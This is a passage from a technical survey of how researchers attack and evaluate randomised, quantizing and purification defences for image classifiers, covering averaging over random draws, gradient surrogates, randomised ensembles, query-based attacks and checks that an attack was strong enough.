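Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of the activations in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on their sizes, and scales up the rest. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over k = 10 draws at each step and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because the defence divided by numbers close to zero. The averaged gradient was slightly inexact because the pruning probabilities depend on the image, but it was accurate enough for the attack to succeed.

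The other defence resizes each ImageNet photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels across, then pads it with zeros at a random position to 331 pixels. That allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The strongest attack by its designers used a small, fixed set of these combinations and left 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible". But EOT needs only a sample of the combinations at each step, and Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

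The designers' attack failed because the adversarial images overfitted to the fixed set of patterns. Drawing new patterns at each step prevents this. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues drew only some new poses at each step for their 3D objects, because rendering each one took a lot of computation. They averaged over batches of 40 poses and reused up to 80% of each batch at the next step, so at least 8 poses were always new.

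### How many draws?

Suppose the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 across draws. The average of k draws has a standard deviation of 1/√k. If the errors in this average are roughly normal, it has the correct sign with probability Φ(0.2√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 0.58 for k = 1, 0.74 for k = 10 and 0.98 for k = 100. A pixel with a mean of 0.02 would need 10,000 draws to reach 0.98, because dividing the mean by ten multiplies the required number of draws by a hundred.

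Attackers typically use about 10 to 30 draws, according to *Stochastic Security* (2020). Whether that is enough depends on the defence and the perturbation budget. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) settled on 10 draws after finding no significant gain from more. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a random defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws, and robust accuracy fell with each increase. The drop from 10 to 20 draws was 1.06 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and 6.34 points at 8/255. At the larger budget, accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so the 20-draw figure probably overstates the defence's robustness.

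The number of gradient passes grows in proportion to k. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images needs 20 million passes, compared with 1 million for ordinary PGD. At 1,000 passes a second, the attack takes about five and a half hours instead of 17 minutes. Halving the error of the averaged gradient would require four times as many draws, or about 22 hours.

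### More draws or more steps

The attacker can instead use the same number of passes to take more steps, with one draw per step. In the example above, a single-draw step moves the pixel the right way 58% of the time, so over many steps it drifts towards the correct limit. With steps of ε/4, the pixel ends up about half of ε from the limit on average, because each wrong step moves it back so far. With steps of ε/100, the average distance is less than 3% of ε, though the pixel takes several hundred steps to get there. Many small steps therefore average out the randomness much as EOT does.

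Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested this on five defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT. They kept the earlier attack code, set the number of draws to one, and adjusted the step size and number of steps. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success | Steps with one draw | Success |
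|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random input transformations | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Defence by Xiao and colleagues | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Defence by Roth and colleagues | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

An attack of 200 steps, with one fresh random draw per step, broke random resizing and padding, which had kept 32.8% accuracy against an attack that used a fixed set of patterns. Fresh draws therefore mattered more than averaging. Another attack broke activation pruning with a tenth of the original number of passes. In the last row, both attacks used 4,000 passes, and the one with EOT did slightly better.

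Averaging helps more when the defence is more random. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of half the pixel range, and tried to make the network choose a particular wrong label. With 1,000 passes per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged 10 draws at each, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each. With half as much noise, PGD did well without averaging if it ran for more steps. Gao and colleagues recommend tuning a standard attack first and adding EOT if that attack falls short. Working in this order also shows how much protection the randomness gives.

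A preset number of draws does not replace this tuning. AutoAttack's mode for random models uses 20 draws, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that it did worse than the standard mode against their random transformations.

### Averaging losses or outputs

The two founding papers average different quantities. The 2017 paper averages the logarithm of the target label's probability, which amounts to averaging the loss. The 2018 paper writes the objective as the average of the network's outputs, so an attacker who follows it would average the probabilities and then compute one loss.

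Whether the attacker averages the losses or the probabilities changes how much each draw influences the gradient. Suppose three draws give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. The slope of each loss with respect to the correct label's logit (its score before the network converts scores to probabilities) has size 1 − p. If the attacker averages the losses, the draw at 0.01 gets 62% of the weight, although the network is already wrong there. The slope of the probability itself is p(1 − p), so averaging the probabilities gives 71% of the weight to the draw at 0.5, where the network is undecided, and only 3% to the one at 0.01.

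Averaging outputs also matches defences that average several runs before answering. For a defence that answers after a single run, the attacker wants to lower the chance of a correct answer, and the average probability approximates that chance more closely. However, the gradient nearly vanishes when every draw gives the correct label a probability p near 1, because each draw's contribution is scaled by p(1 − p). Taking the logarithm of the average does not change the gradient's direction. It is safer to try both objectives.

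### What counts as success

A random model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts. Suppose the defence gives one particular wrong label on 60% of runs and the correct label on the rest:

| Rule for counting the attack as successful | Chance that this image counts |
|---|---|
| Wrong on a single run | 60% |
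| Wrong in a majority vote of 500 runs | almost 100% |
| Wrong at least once in ten runs | 99.99% |
| Wrong on all ten runs | 0.6% |

Gao and colleagues used the majority vote of 500 runs. The ten-out-of-ten rule is the hardest on the attacker, so the near-total success that Athalye and colleagues reported under it is strong evidence. They also applied this rule to activation pruning, which kept less than 10% accuracy at ε = 0.031.

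*Stochastic Security* argues that evaluators should judge a randomised defence by its average output over many draws. This average barely varies between runs, so the defence effectively becomes a deterministic classifier. With too few draws, an evaluator may count an attack as successful on a borderline image that the full average would classify correctly.

An attacker who can keep submitting the same image needs only one error. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that a model that is right with probability p on each run is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.95, twenty tries give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one error. If the defence instead reuses one fixed random draw, it gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help. They confirmed this on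 randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Even with 100 copies per vote, its accuracy under repeated tries fell below that of the fixed version.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether the randomness made the defences robust. For DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the original defence. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the noise removal. The 21-point gap between fresh and fixed noise may partly reflect a weak attack, since three patterns are few enough for an attacker to average over exactly.

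Keeping the final draw secret can still provide some real protection. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) made adversarial examples against such a defence with one fixed set of random values and tested them with another. Robust accuracy was consistent with earlier figures for the fully random defence. The EOT gradient correlated with the gradient it was meant to approximate only slightly better than gradients from different draws correlated with each other, so the paper likens EOT to a transfer attack between draws. The low correlation may not be a fault in EOT, since an attacker who does not know the final draw can only aim for the best average result. It could also mean that k was too small, in which case more draws would help.

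### Randomised ensembles

A randomised ensemble holds several networks and picks one at random for each image. With only two or three networks, the attacker can compute the average loss exactly, without sampling. Even so, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that maximising the average loss can miss adversarial examples.

Suppose a defence picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability, and the attacker's change δ can have a straight-line length (ℓ2 norm) of at most 1. The classifiers' scores are 0.9 − δ₁ and 0.9 − δ₂, and a negative score means an error. The average gradient points along the diagonal, so PGD ends at (0.71, 0.71), where both scores are still positive, at 0.19, and the attack fails. The change (1, 0) would fool the first classifier, and so the ensemble half the time. PGD ends on the diagonal instead because the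 average loss is higher there, at 0.60 compared with 0.54. Minimising the average probability of the correct label does not help either, because that average is lower on the diagonal, at 0.55 compared with 0.59.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the ensemble's networks one at a time. For each network, it estimates the smallest change that would fool it, combines this with the change so far and rescales the result to the allowed size. It keeps the new change only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. They proved that for two-class linear classifiers that all classify the original image correctly, ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee.

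They then attacked an ensemble of two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Under PGD on the average loss, the ensemble had 61.1% robust accuracy, compared with 45.7% for a single adversarially trained network. Under ARC it had 40.7%, less than the single network. Restarting PGD from ten random points left the ensemble with 63.0%, slightly more than a single run without a random start. Restarts didn't help because they only search for a higher average loss, which was the wrong objective.

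The accuracy of an ensemble of three networks, trained to be vulnerable to different changes, fell from 43.4% under PGD to 14.9% under ARC. If ARC had fooled only one network per image, accuracy could not have fallen below 67%. On average, about two and a half of the three networks misclassified each image under ARC.

Randomised ensembles can still help in principle, and *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives limits on how much. If the best attack on one network causes an error rate of 50% and the best attack on another causes 60%, the best attack on any random mixture of the two causes an error rate between 30% and 60%. Compared with using the better network alone, mixing could therefore lower the error rate by up to 20 percentage points or raise it by up to 10.

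### Attacks that see only the scores

Many attackers can submit images to a model but can't compute its gradient. Some estimate the gradient by comparing the model's scores for two slightly different images. Others try random changes to the image. The Square attack, for example, changes square patches and keeps a change if the correct label's lead over the others shrinks. Randomness in the scores disrupts both methods, but the attacker can reduce this randomness by submitting each image k times and averaging the scores.

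In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every submitted image. They showed that its strength depends on the size of this noise relative to the changes the attacker uses to probe the model. When both were 0.01, a common gradient-estimating attack almost never failed. Attackers can make larger changes to drown out the noise, but this makes their gradient estimates less accurate. Raising the changes from 0.01 to 0.05 increased that attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

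Averaging over k queries per update also means that an attacker with a fixed number of queries can make only 1/k as many updates. Qin and colleagues concluded that averaging had limited effect against their defence. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studied a defence that adds noise inside the network instead, and found that averaging over 5 or 10 queries helped the attacker even when the total number of queries stayed the same.

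The most recent test covers many more draws. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) propose multiplying all of a model's logits by one random positive factor. The label with the highest score stays the same, so the defence doesn't change the model's accuracy, but that label's lead over the others, which the attacker is trying to reduce, varies from query to query. The table shows the success rate of the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.05. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on every image in the paper's main test.

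| Queries averaged (k) | Factor from 0.5 to 10 | Factor from 0.5 to 1,000 | Gaussian input noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 56.8% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 82.7% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 70.1% | 92.8% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% | 83.7% |

The first three rows come from 2,000 images and the last three from 1,000, so small differences between them mean little. But the success rate against the wider range of factors rose from 42.5% at k = 10 to 75.7% at k = 25, so an evaluator who stopped at k = 10 would have overestimated the defence. Success against input noise fell after k = 25, probably because the paper allows 10,000 queries per image, which leaves 100 updates at k = 100. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness, and present the defence as a way to increase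 the effort an attack takes.

The attack may need fewer queries than the table suggests, because an attacker who sees the logits does not have to average. In the paper's threat model, the defence returns all the scaled logits. If the true logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the factor is 3, the attacker sees 12, 6 and 3. Dividing each set by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares) gives the same three numbers, so the factor cancels after one query. The rescaled lead still reaches zero exactly where the label changes, and the attacker can use it to guide the search. With averaging, if the factor ranged from 0.5 to 1,000, the attacker would need more than 6,000 queries per image to tell apart two images whose leads differ by 1%.

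## Attacking a defence that both rounds and randomises

Some defences combine rounding with randomness. Randomised discretization, for example, adds noise to each pixel before rounding it. Other defences put the image through a random series of operations, some of which have no useful derivative. The attacker must then use a surrogate for the rounding and average over the randomness in the same attack.

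### The joint algorithm

```
function defend(x, theta):               # theta = one random draw
    forward pass:   run the real defence, rounding included
    backward pass:  use the exact derivative of each step that has one,
                    and a surrogate for each step that does not

x = x0 + random change within eps
repeat T times:
    g = 0
    repeat k times:
        theta = a new random draw
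        g = g + gradient of J(f(defend(x, theta)), y) with respect to x
    x = x + alpha * sign(g / k)
    clip x to within eps of x0, and to the range 0 to 1
return x                                 # then test x on new draws
```

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) gives the same estimator with the identity as the surrogate. The attacker runs the defence k times, computes the undefended classifier's gradient at each result, and applies the average to the original image. The attacker averages the gradients before taking the sign, so draws with larger gradients count for more.

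### Why averaging alone fails

EOT can't replace the surrogate, because the average of many zero gradients is still zero, even though the averaged output changes with the input. With two-bit rounding and uniform noise one bin wide, the averaged output equals the pixel value, so its slope is 1.

The rise comes entirely from draws that cross a threshold. When the pixel moves from 0.40 to 0.41, 3% of the draws switch from 1/3 to 2/3, which raises the average by 3% of 1/3, or 0.01. A derivative describes an infinitely small change, which is too small to move any given draw across a threshold, so averaging the derivatives of more draws doesn't capture the rise.

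EOT can get past the masking that quantization causes, as Huang and colleagues suggest, only if the attacker also uses a surrogate or if some gradient survives, for example because the network rounds only its weights. Even then, averaging makes a difference only if the model is random or the attacker adds noise to it.

### How noise improves the straight-through estimator

The averaged output of a quantizer has a slope that we can calculate. Let Δ be the distance between levels, tᵢ the thresholds and n the noise. The output starts at the lowest level and rises by Δ for each threshold that x + n exceeds, so

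E[Q(x + n)] = lowest level + Δ · Σᵢ P(x + n > tᵢ)

Raising x slightly increases each probability at a rate equal to the density of the noise at tᵢ − x. Writing p for that density, the slope is

d/dx E[Q(x + n)] = Δ · Σᵢ p(tᵢ − x)

Uniform noise one bin wide has density 1/Δ over a range of width Δ. Exactly one threshold falls within that range, so the quantizer's average output has slope Δ · 1/Δ = 1, the value STE assumes. If the model behind the quantizer is linear with weights w, its average output is w · x and the gradient of that average is w. STE returns w on every draw, so it is exact even with a single draw (k = 1).

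With Gaussian noise, the slope depends on where the pixel is and on the standard deviation σ. For the two-bit quantizer:

| σ | Slope at the threshold 1/2 | Slope in the middle of a bin, at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.43 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The identity is therefore almost exact when σ is 0.2, or 60% of the bin width. At σ = 0.1 it is wrong by about a third, and at σ = 0.03 it no longer resembles the true slope. An attacker who knows σ can use the formula as the surrogate instead of the identity. For a linear model behind a quantized input, this would not change a PGD attack, because the slope is always positive and PGD keeps only the sign. It can change the attack when activations are quantized, because the slopes weight the contributions of many units.

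With a nonlinear model, STE is biased even under uniform noise. In the earlier example, with the loss J(z) = (z − 0.4)² and a pixel value of 0.45, STE without noise points the wrong way. With uniform noise one bin wide, 35% of draws round to 2/3, where the slope of the loss is +0.533, and the rest round to 1/3, where it is −0.133. The averaged STE gradient is then 0.35 × 0.533 − 0.65 × 0.133 = +0.10. The true slope of the averaged loss is +0.20, so the estimate has the right sign but is half the right size.

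The noise helps here because it lets the attacker measure the slope at both neighbouring levels, but it doesn't always help enough. At a pixel value of 0.36, only 8% of draws round up, and the averaged estimate is −0.08 although the true slope is still +0.20. More draws would only bring the estimate closer to −0.08, because averaging reduces random error but not bias.

### Estimating the slope without a surrogate

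If the noise is Gaussian, the attacker can avoid the surrogate altogether. Let F be the loss as a function of the noisy image, with the rounding and the classifier both inside F. Then

∇ₓ E[F(x + n)] = E[F(x + n) · n] / σ²

Let the noisy image be u = x + n. The average of F weights each possible u by the density of the noise at u − x. Changing x shifts only this density, not F(u), and the density is smooth even if F has jumps. The derivative of a Gaussian density with respect to x is the density times (u − x)/σ², and u − x is the noise n. The formula therefore uses values of the loss but not its derivatives. With σ = 0.1 and the two-bit quantizer as F, it gives the same slope of 1.34 at the threshold.

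This estimate is unbiased but very noisy. Using each draw twice, once as +n and once as −n, removes the part of the loss that doesn't change:

[F(x + n) − F(x − n)] · n / (2σ²)

Even if F is roughly linear, each component of this estimate has a random error about as large as the length of the whole gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so that error is about √3,072 ≈ 55 times a typical component. The attacker needs about 3,072 pairs, or 6,144 runs of the model, to get the sign of a typical component right 84% of the time. STE estimates every component with one forward and one backward pass, but its estimates are biased. The surrogate-free estimate is therefore most useful as a check on STE, or when no surrogate works well.

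### Adding noise to a deterministic defence

The attacker can also add noise to a defence that has none. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this to k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps the largest activations in each layer (one in ten in the version they attacked) and sets the rest to zero. The network is deterministic, but a tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive and make the output jump.

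The defence's designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, against perturbations of up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the designers had used. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss near an image, it stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed roughly constant again within a 0.1% change to the image. The gradient described only the small plateau around the current image.

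The successful attack drew 20,000 Gaussian perturbations at each step, with a standard deviation equal to the budget, and averaged over them. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, so the defence had undone the benefit of adversarial training. The attack took a lot of computation, using 2 million perturbed images for each image attacked.

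The paper describes this attack as estimating the slope from differences in the loss, but its formula averages gradients. Either method could work against k-winners-take-all. The surviving activations pass a gradient back, so the slope between jumps is not exactly zero, and averaging many such slopes can reveal a common direction. The average leaves out the jumps themselves, which differences in the loss would include. A hard quantizer has zero slope between jumps, so only loss differences or a surrogate would work against it.

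An attacker who adds noise to a deterministic quantizer also has to choose the size of the noise. With two-bit rounding, a standard deviation of 8/255 (about 0.03) gives almost no slope in the middle of a bin. This doesn't hurt the attack if the defence rounds the input, because a budget of 8/255 can't move a pixel from the middle of a bin to a threshold. Larger noise would average over changes that the attacker isn't allowed to make.

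### Random image transformations

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 defence, applies a random selection of image transformations in random order. Some, such as JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels, involve rounding. Its designers attacked it with learned surrogates, small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation.

Because BaRT's designers could not release their code, Sitawarin and colleagues re-implemented the defence and attacked it with different gradients. They used 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a budget of 16/255 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The full set had 26 transformations, 21 of them differentiable.

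| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Learned surrogates, identity for a few | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, learned surrogates elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact for every transformation | – | 26.1% |

The learned surrogates did worse than the identity, even though the researchers had trained them to match the transformations. Attacks using them overestimated robust accuracy by 39 points on the differentiable set, where the attacker did not need a surrogate. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from bad gradients through ordinary transformations. Adding the five non-differentiable transformations barely changed accuracy under the best attack.

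Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Each output pixel of a surrogate network depended only on input pixels less than 11 pixels away in a 224-pixel-wide image, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moved pixels farther than that. The networks were trained on untransformed images but received partly transformed ones during the attack. The transformations were also applied in sequence, so one bad gradient could spoil all the others.

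They then built the strongest defence of this kind they could. They replaced the non-differentiable transformations with smooth versions and used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly the defence applied each one. The defence averaged the network's probabilities over several random draws.

| Attack | Accuracy, Imagenette (16/255) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
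| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Their attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

AutoAttack was the weakest attack on both datasets, partly because it usually stops at the first misclassification. Accuracy on Imagenette was still 77.3% after counting as wrong every image that the model misclassified at least once during the attack.

The tuned defence was smooth, so the gap between 70.8% and 6.3% has nothing to do with rounding. It comes from how the attack handled the randomness, and Sitawarin and colleagues changed three things:

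- **The loss.** They averaged the logits over the draws and maximised the lead of the highest wrong label over the correct one. Ordinary EOT averages the usual loss instead.
- **The variance of the gradient.** The new loss gave gradients that differed less from draw to draw. Halving the gradient that flows through the main layers, relative to the skip connections, reduced the variance further. Across the attacks they compared, lower variance went with lower accuracy. They also tried three other methods that people use to make adversarial examples transfer between models, but none of them helped consistently.
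- **Momentum.** Their attack moved the image along a running total of recent gradient signs. At each step it multiplied the old total by a constant below 1 and added the new signs. With a constant of 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still has 35% of its original weight, so the attack also averages over earlier draws. The best constant varied between settings, so they kept six totals with different constants and averaged them.

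The table shows how the changes worked separately and together on Imagenette.

| New loss and skip-connection weighting | Momentum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70.8% |
| Yes | No | 51% |
| No | Yes | 23% |
| Yes | Yes | 6.3% |

Momentum made the largest difference. It adds almost no computation, whereas averaging over more draws adds computation to every step. However, the attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off.

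This slow convergence also made adversarial training less useful. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained the defence on adversarial examples from a 50-step version of their attack, its accuracy on Imagenette rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary adversarially trained network without random transformations. On CIFAR-10, training raised the defence's accuracy from 29.9% to 41.3%, but two adversarially trained networks without randomness reached 45.3% and 46.9%.

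Tramèr and colleagues found another case in which the loss mattered more than the averaging. A defence by Roth and colleagues rejects an image if adding noise changes its logits too much. PGD with EOT rarely beat it, because PGD makes the network far more confident than it is on ordinary images, and the defence detects this. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The version of the defence with one kind of noise misclassified every attacked image and detected 17% of them. It detected none after they added EOT to the new loss.

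### Purification defences

Purifiers use a generative model to remove adversarial changes from an image before classification, usually after adding noise, as DiffPure does. They do not round, but their output is random. Attackers have often used the identity as a surrogate for the whole purifier to save time and memory.

*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) describes a defence that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and averages the classifier's probabilities over ten purified copies. They measured 70.01% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, against an attack that used the identity as its surrogate for purification and took 40 steps with 15 draws per step. They also listed a full-gradient attack but gave no result for it in their main comparison.

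Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked this purifier and three other defences with gradients computed through the defence. Against DiffPure, GDMP and the purifier by Yoon and colleagues, they used PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step.

| Defence | Identity surrogate | Gradient through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 66.91% | 33.48% |
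| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists similar accuracies for the purifier by Yoon and colleagues: 70.01% with the identity and EOT, and 37.27% under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim's 33.48% is for the same type of classifier, and they report 37.11% for a larger one. The figures differ by a few points between sources, but in each source accuracy roughly halves when the attacker stops using the identity.

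The main cause of the difference is the surrogate, which leaves out how the purifier mixes pixels. Too few steps or draws can't explain the difference. Yoon and colleagues also ran the identity attack for 100 steps, and accuracy fell only from 70.01% to 69.71%. Lee and Kim used 20 draws instead of 15, but their identity attack still left accuracy at 66.91%.

Suppose a purifier replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the classifier's gradient at the purified image is (3, −1). The identity attack brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the same amount. Their average stays the same, so the classifier's input doesn't change. The chain rule gives the true gradient, (1, 1), so brightening both pixels raises the loss. The identity approximation causes the same error on every draw, so EOT can't correct it.

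The original tests contained a hint of this. Yoon and colleagues tried a version of their purifier without added noise, which kept 76.87% accuracy under the identity attack but only 47.6% under a gradient-free attack that estimated the gradient from differences in the loss. Against the noisy version, the gradient-free attack was weaker than the identity attack, leaving 80.80% accuracy. It used 1,280 queries per estimate, fewer than the number of pixel values, and the added noise probably obscured the differences in loss.

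The identity attack can also hide the effect of a design choice. GDMP steers the purified image to stay similar to the original. Lee and Kim tested it without steering and with steering based on each of two similarity measures, and accuracy under the identity attack was between 74% and 76% in all three cases. When the attack used gradients through the purifier, accuracy was 38.44% without steering, 24.06% with one measure and 6.88% with the other, so steering made the defence much weaker.

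When the full gradient doesn't fit in memory, Lee and Kim recommend running a shorter version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The attacker computes the exact gradient of the short version and tests the resulting image on the full purifier. The short version replaces the full one in both the forward and backward passes, but because it also purifies the image, its gradients can resemble the real ones. DiffPure's designers had instead used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving an equation for the gradient numerically. The adjoint attack left the defence with 74.38% accuracy, compared with 46.84% for the attack using the shorter purifier, so even a method that is exact in theory can give a weak attack.

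AutoAttack again did worse than PGD with EOT. It left 59.53% accuracy for the purifier by Yoon and colleagues and 63.60% for DiffPure.

Three purifiers from 2025 and 2026 show how differently researchers still test these defences. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | Attack | Steps × draws | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDAD | PGD on the whole defence | 200 × 20 | 67.53% |
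| PurSAMERE | Identity surrogate | 200 × 1 | 67.9% |
| TARO-2 | Identity surrogate | 50 × 15 | 88.90% |
| TARO-2 | PGD with a one-step approximation of the gradient | 20 × 20 | 88.27% |
| TARO-2 | AutoAttack with EOT, full gradient | – | 71.09% |

*DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) followed Lee and Kim's settings, using 4,000 gradient passes per image. Its defence scores how adversarial a batch of images looks and purifies only the batches that score above a threshold. This switch is a step function too, so the gradient through either branch contains no information about how to flip it. An attack aimed at the switch might therefore do better.

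TARO repeatedly adjusts the image towards a target that combines denoised versions at several noise levels, two of them in TARO-2. The attack with 50 steps and 15 draws needs only 750 passes per image, but it uses the identity in place of the full gradient. Accuracy was 18 points lower under the full gradient, which exceeds the margin of error of about eight points for a test of only 128 images. PGD with EOT and the full gradient might reduce accuracy further, since AutoAttack was the weaker attack in Lee and Kim's tests. TARO-2-AA, which also uses a model trained on adversarial changes, held up much better, with 92.49% accuracy under the identity attack and 87.50% under AutoAttack with the full gradient.

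PurSAMERE searches near the input for an image that its generative model can reconstruct well. It reuses the same random numbers every time, which makes it deterministic. Hoang and colleagues let the attacker know those numbers, so one draw per step is enough. But their main tests of the full defence used only the identity surrogate. That surrogate had overstated the accuracy of Yoon and colleagues' purifier by more than 30 points.

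Hoang and colleagues compare PurSAMERE with older purifiers using figures that may come from a stronger attack. They copy 37.65% for Yoon and colleagues, 42.2% for DiffPure and 47.7% for ADBM from the ADBM paper, and list all three as results of identity attacks with EOT. Wesego and Rooshenas list 70.01%, 81.40% and 70.51% for the same three defences under that kind of attack. Hoang and colleagues' figures for the first two are close to what Lee and Kim found with gradients through the purifier, so the identity-attack label is probably wrong. If it is, PurSAMERE's lead over the older defences may be partly or wholly due to the weaker attack used on it.

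## Checking that the attack was strong enough

When an attack fails on an image, either the image has no adversarial example within the budget or the attack missed one. Both cases count towards robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies every unaltered test image correctly, and 60% of those images have adversarial examples. An attack that finds them for only 20% of the images gives a robust accuracy of 80%, when the true figure is 40%. The measured figure can't be too low, because any adversarial example the attack finds is real, so an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues noted that proofs often worked only for networks designed with them in mind.

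Evaluators have often missed adversarial examples even when they tried hard to find them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them with better attacks, even though nearly all the designers had run adaptive attacks. The team needed no new techniques, so they blamed the way people had used the existing ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this cycle of proposing and breaking defences as persistent. Many mistakes in using attacks leave signs that an evaluator can check for, and the order of the checks matters because some mean little until others have passed.

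### First, the gradient

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues check the gradient before running the attack. They compute it for ten images and raise an alarm if it is exactly zero or the computation fails. A zero gradient means the attacker needs a surrogate or a different loss.

A zero gradient can come from an overconfident network or from a step such as rounding. To tell which, the evaluator can divide the logits by a constant greater than 1, which makes the network less confident without changing any classification. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, did this to a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD became much more effective. If dividing the logits brings the gradient back, overconfidence was the problem. If the gradient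 stays at zero, the cause is probably rounding or a similar step.

A nonzero gradient must also point in a direction that increases the loss. For a smooth network, the evaluator can check this by moving the image a tiny distance along the gradient and measuring the change in loss. With rounding, the move has to be large enough to reach another quantization level. In the earlier example with the loss (z − 0.4)², such a move would have shown that the STE slope had the wrong sign.

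A move of one bin is well within a budget of 8/255 with 8-bit rounding but exceeds it with 2-bit rounding. In the 2-bit case, the evaluator can instead move every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which carries some pixels across a rounding threshold. This should raise the loss more than a move with random signs does, and the opposite move should usually lower it.

Carlini and colleagues recommend first attacking a random defence with its randomness fixed to a single draw. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually bring the randomness back and watch the success rate fall.

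### Next, the loss

The loss should mostly rise during the attack. Flat stretches are normal under coarse rounding, but a falling loss means the step is too large or the gradient points the wrong way. If the loss is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps. Pintor and colleagues flag an attack if its last ten steps contribute more than 1% of the total improvement.

The evaluator should measure the loss on the real defence. Pintor and colleagues repeated one evaluation in which the designers of a JPEG-compression defence had attacked the network without the compression. On 78% of the images, the attack fooled the undefended network but not the defended one.

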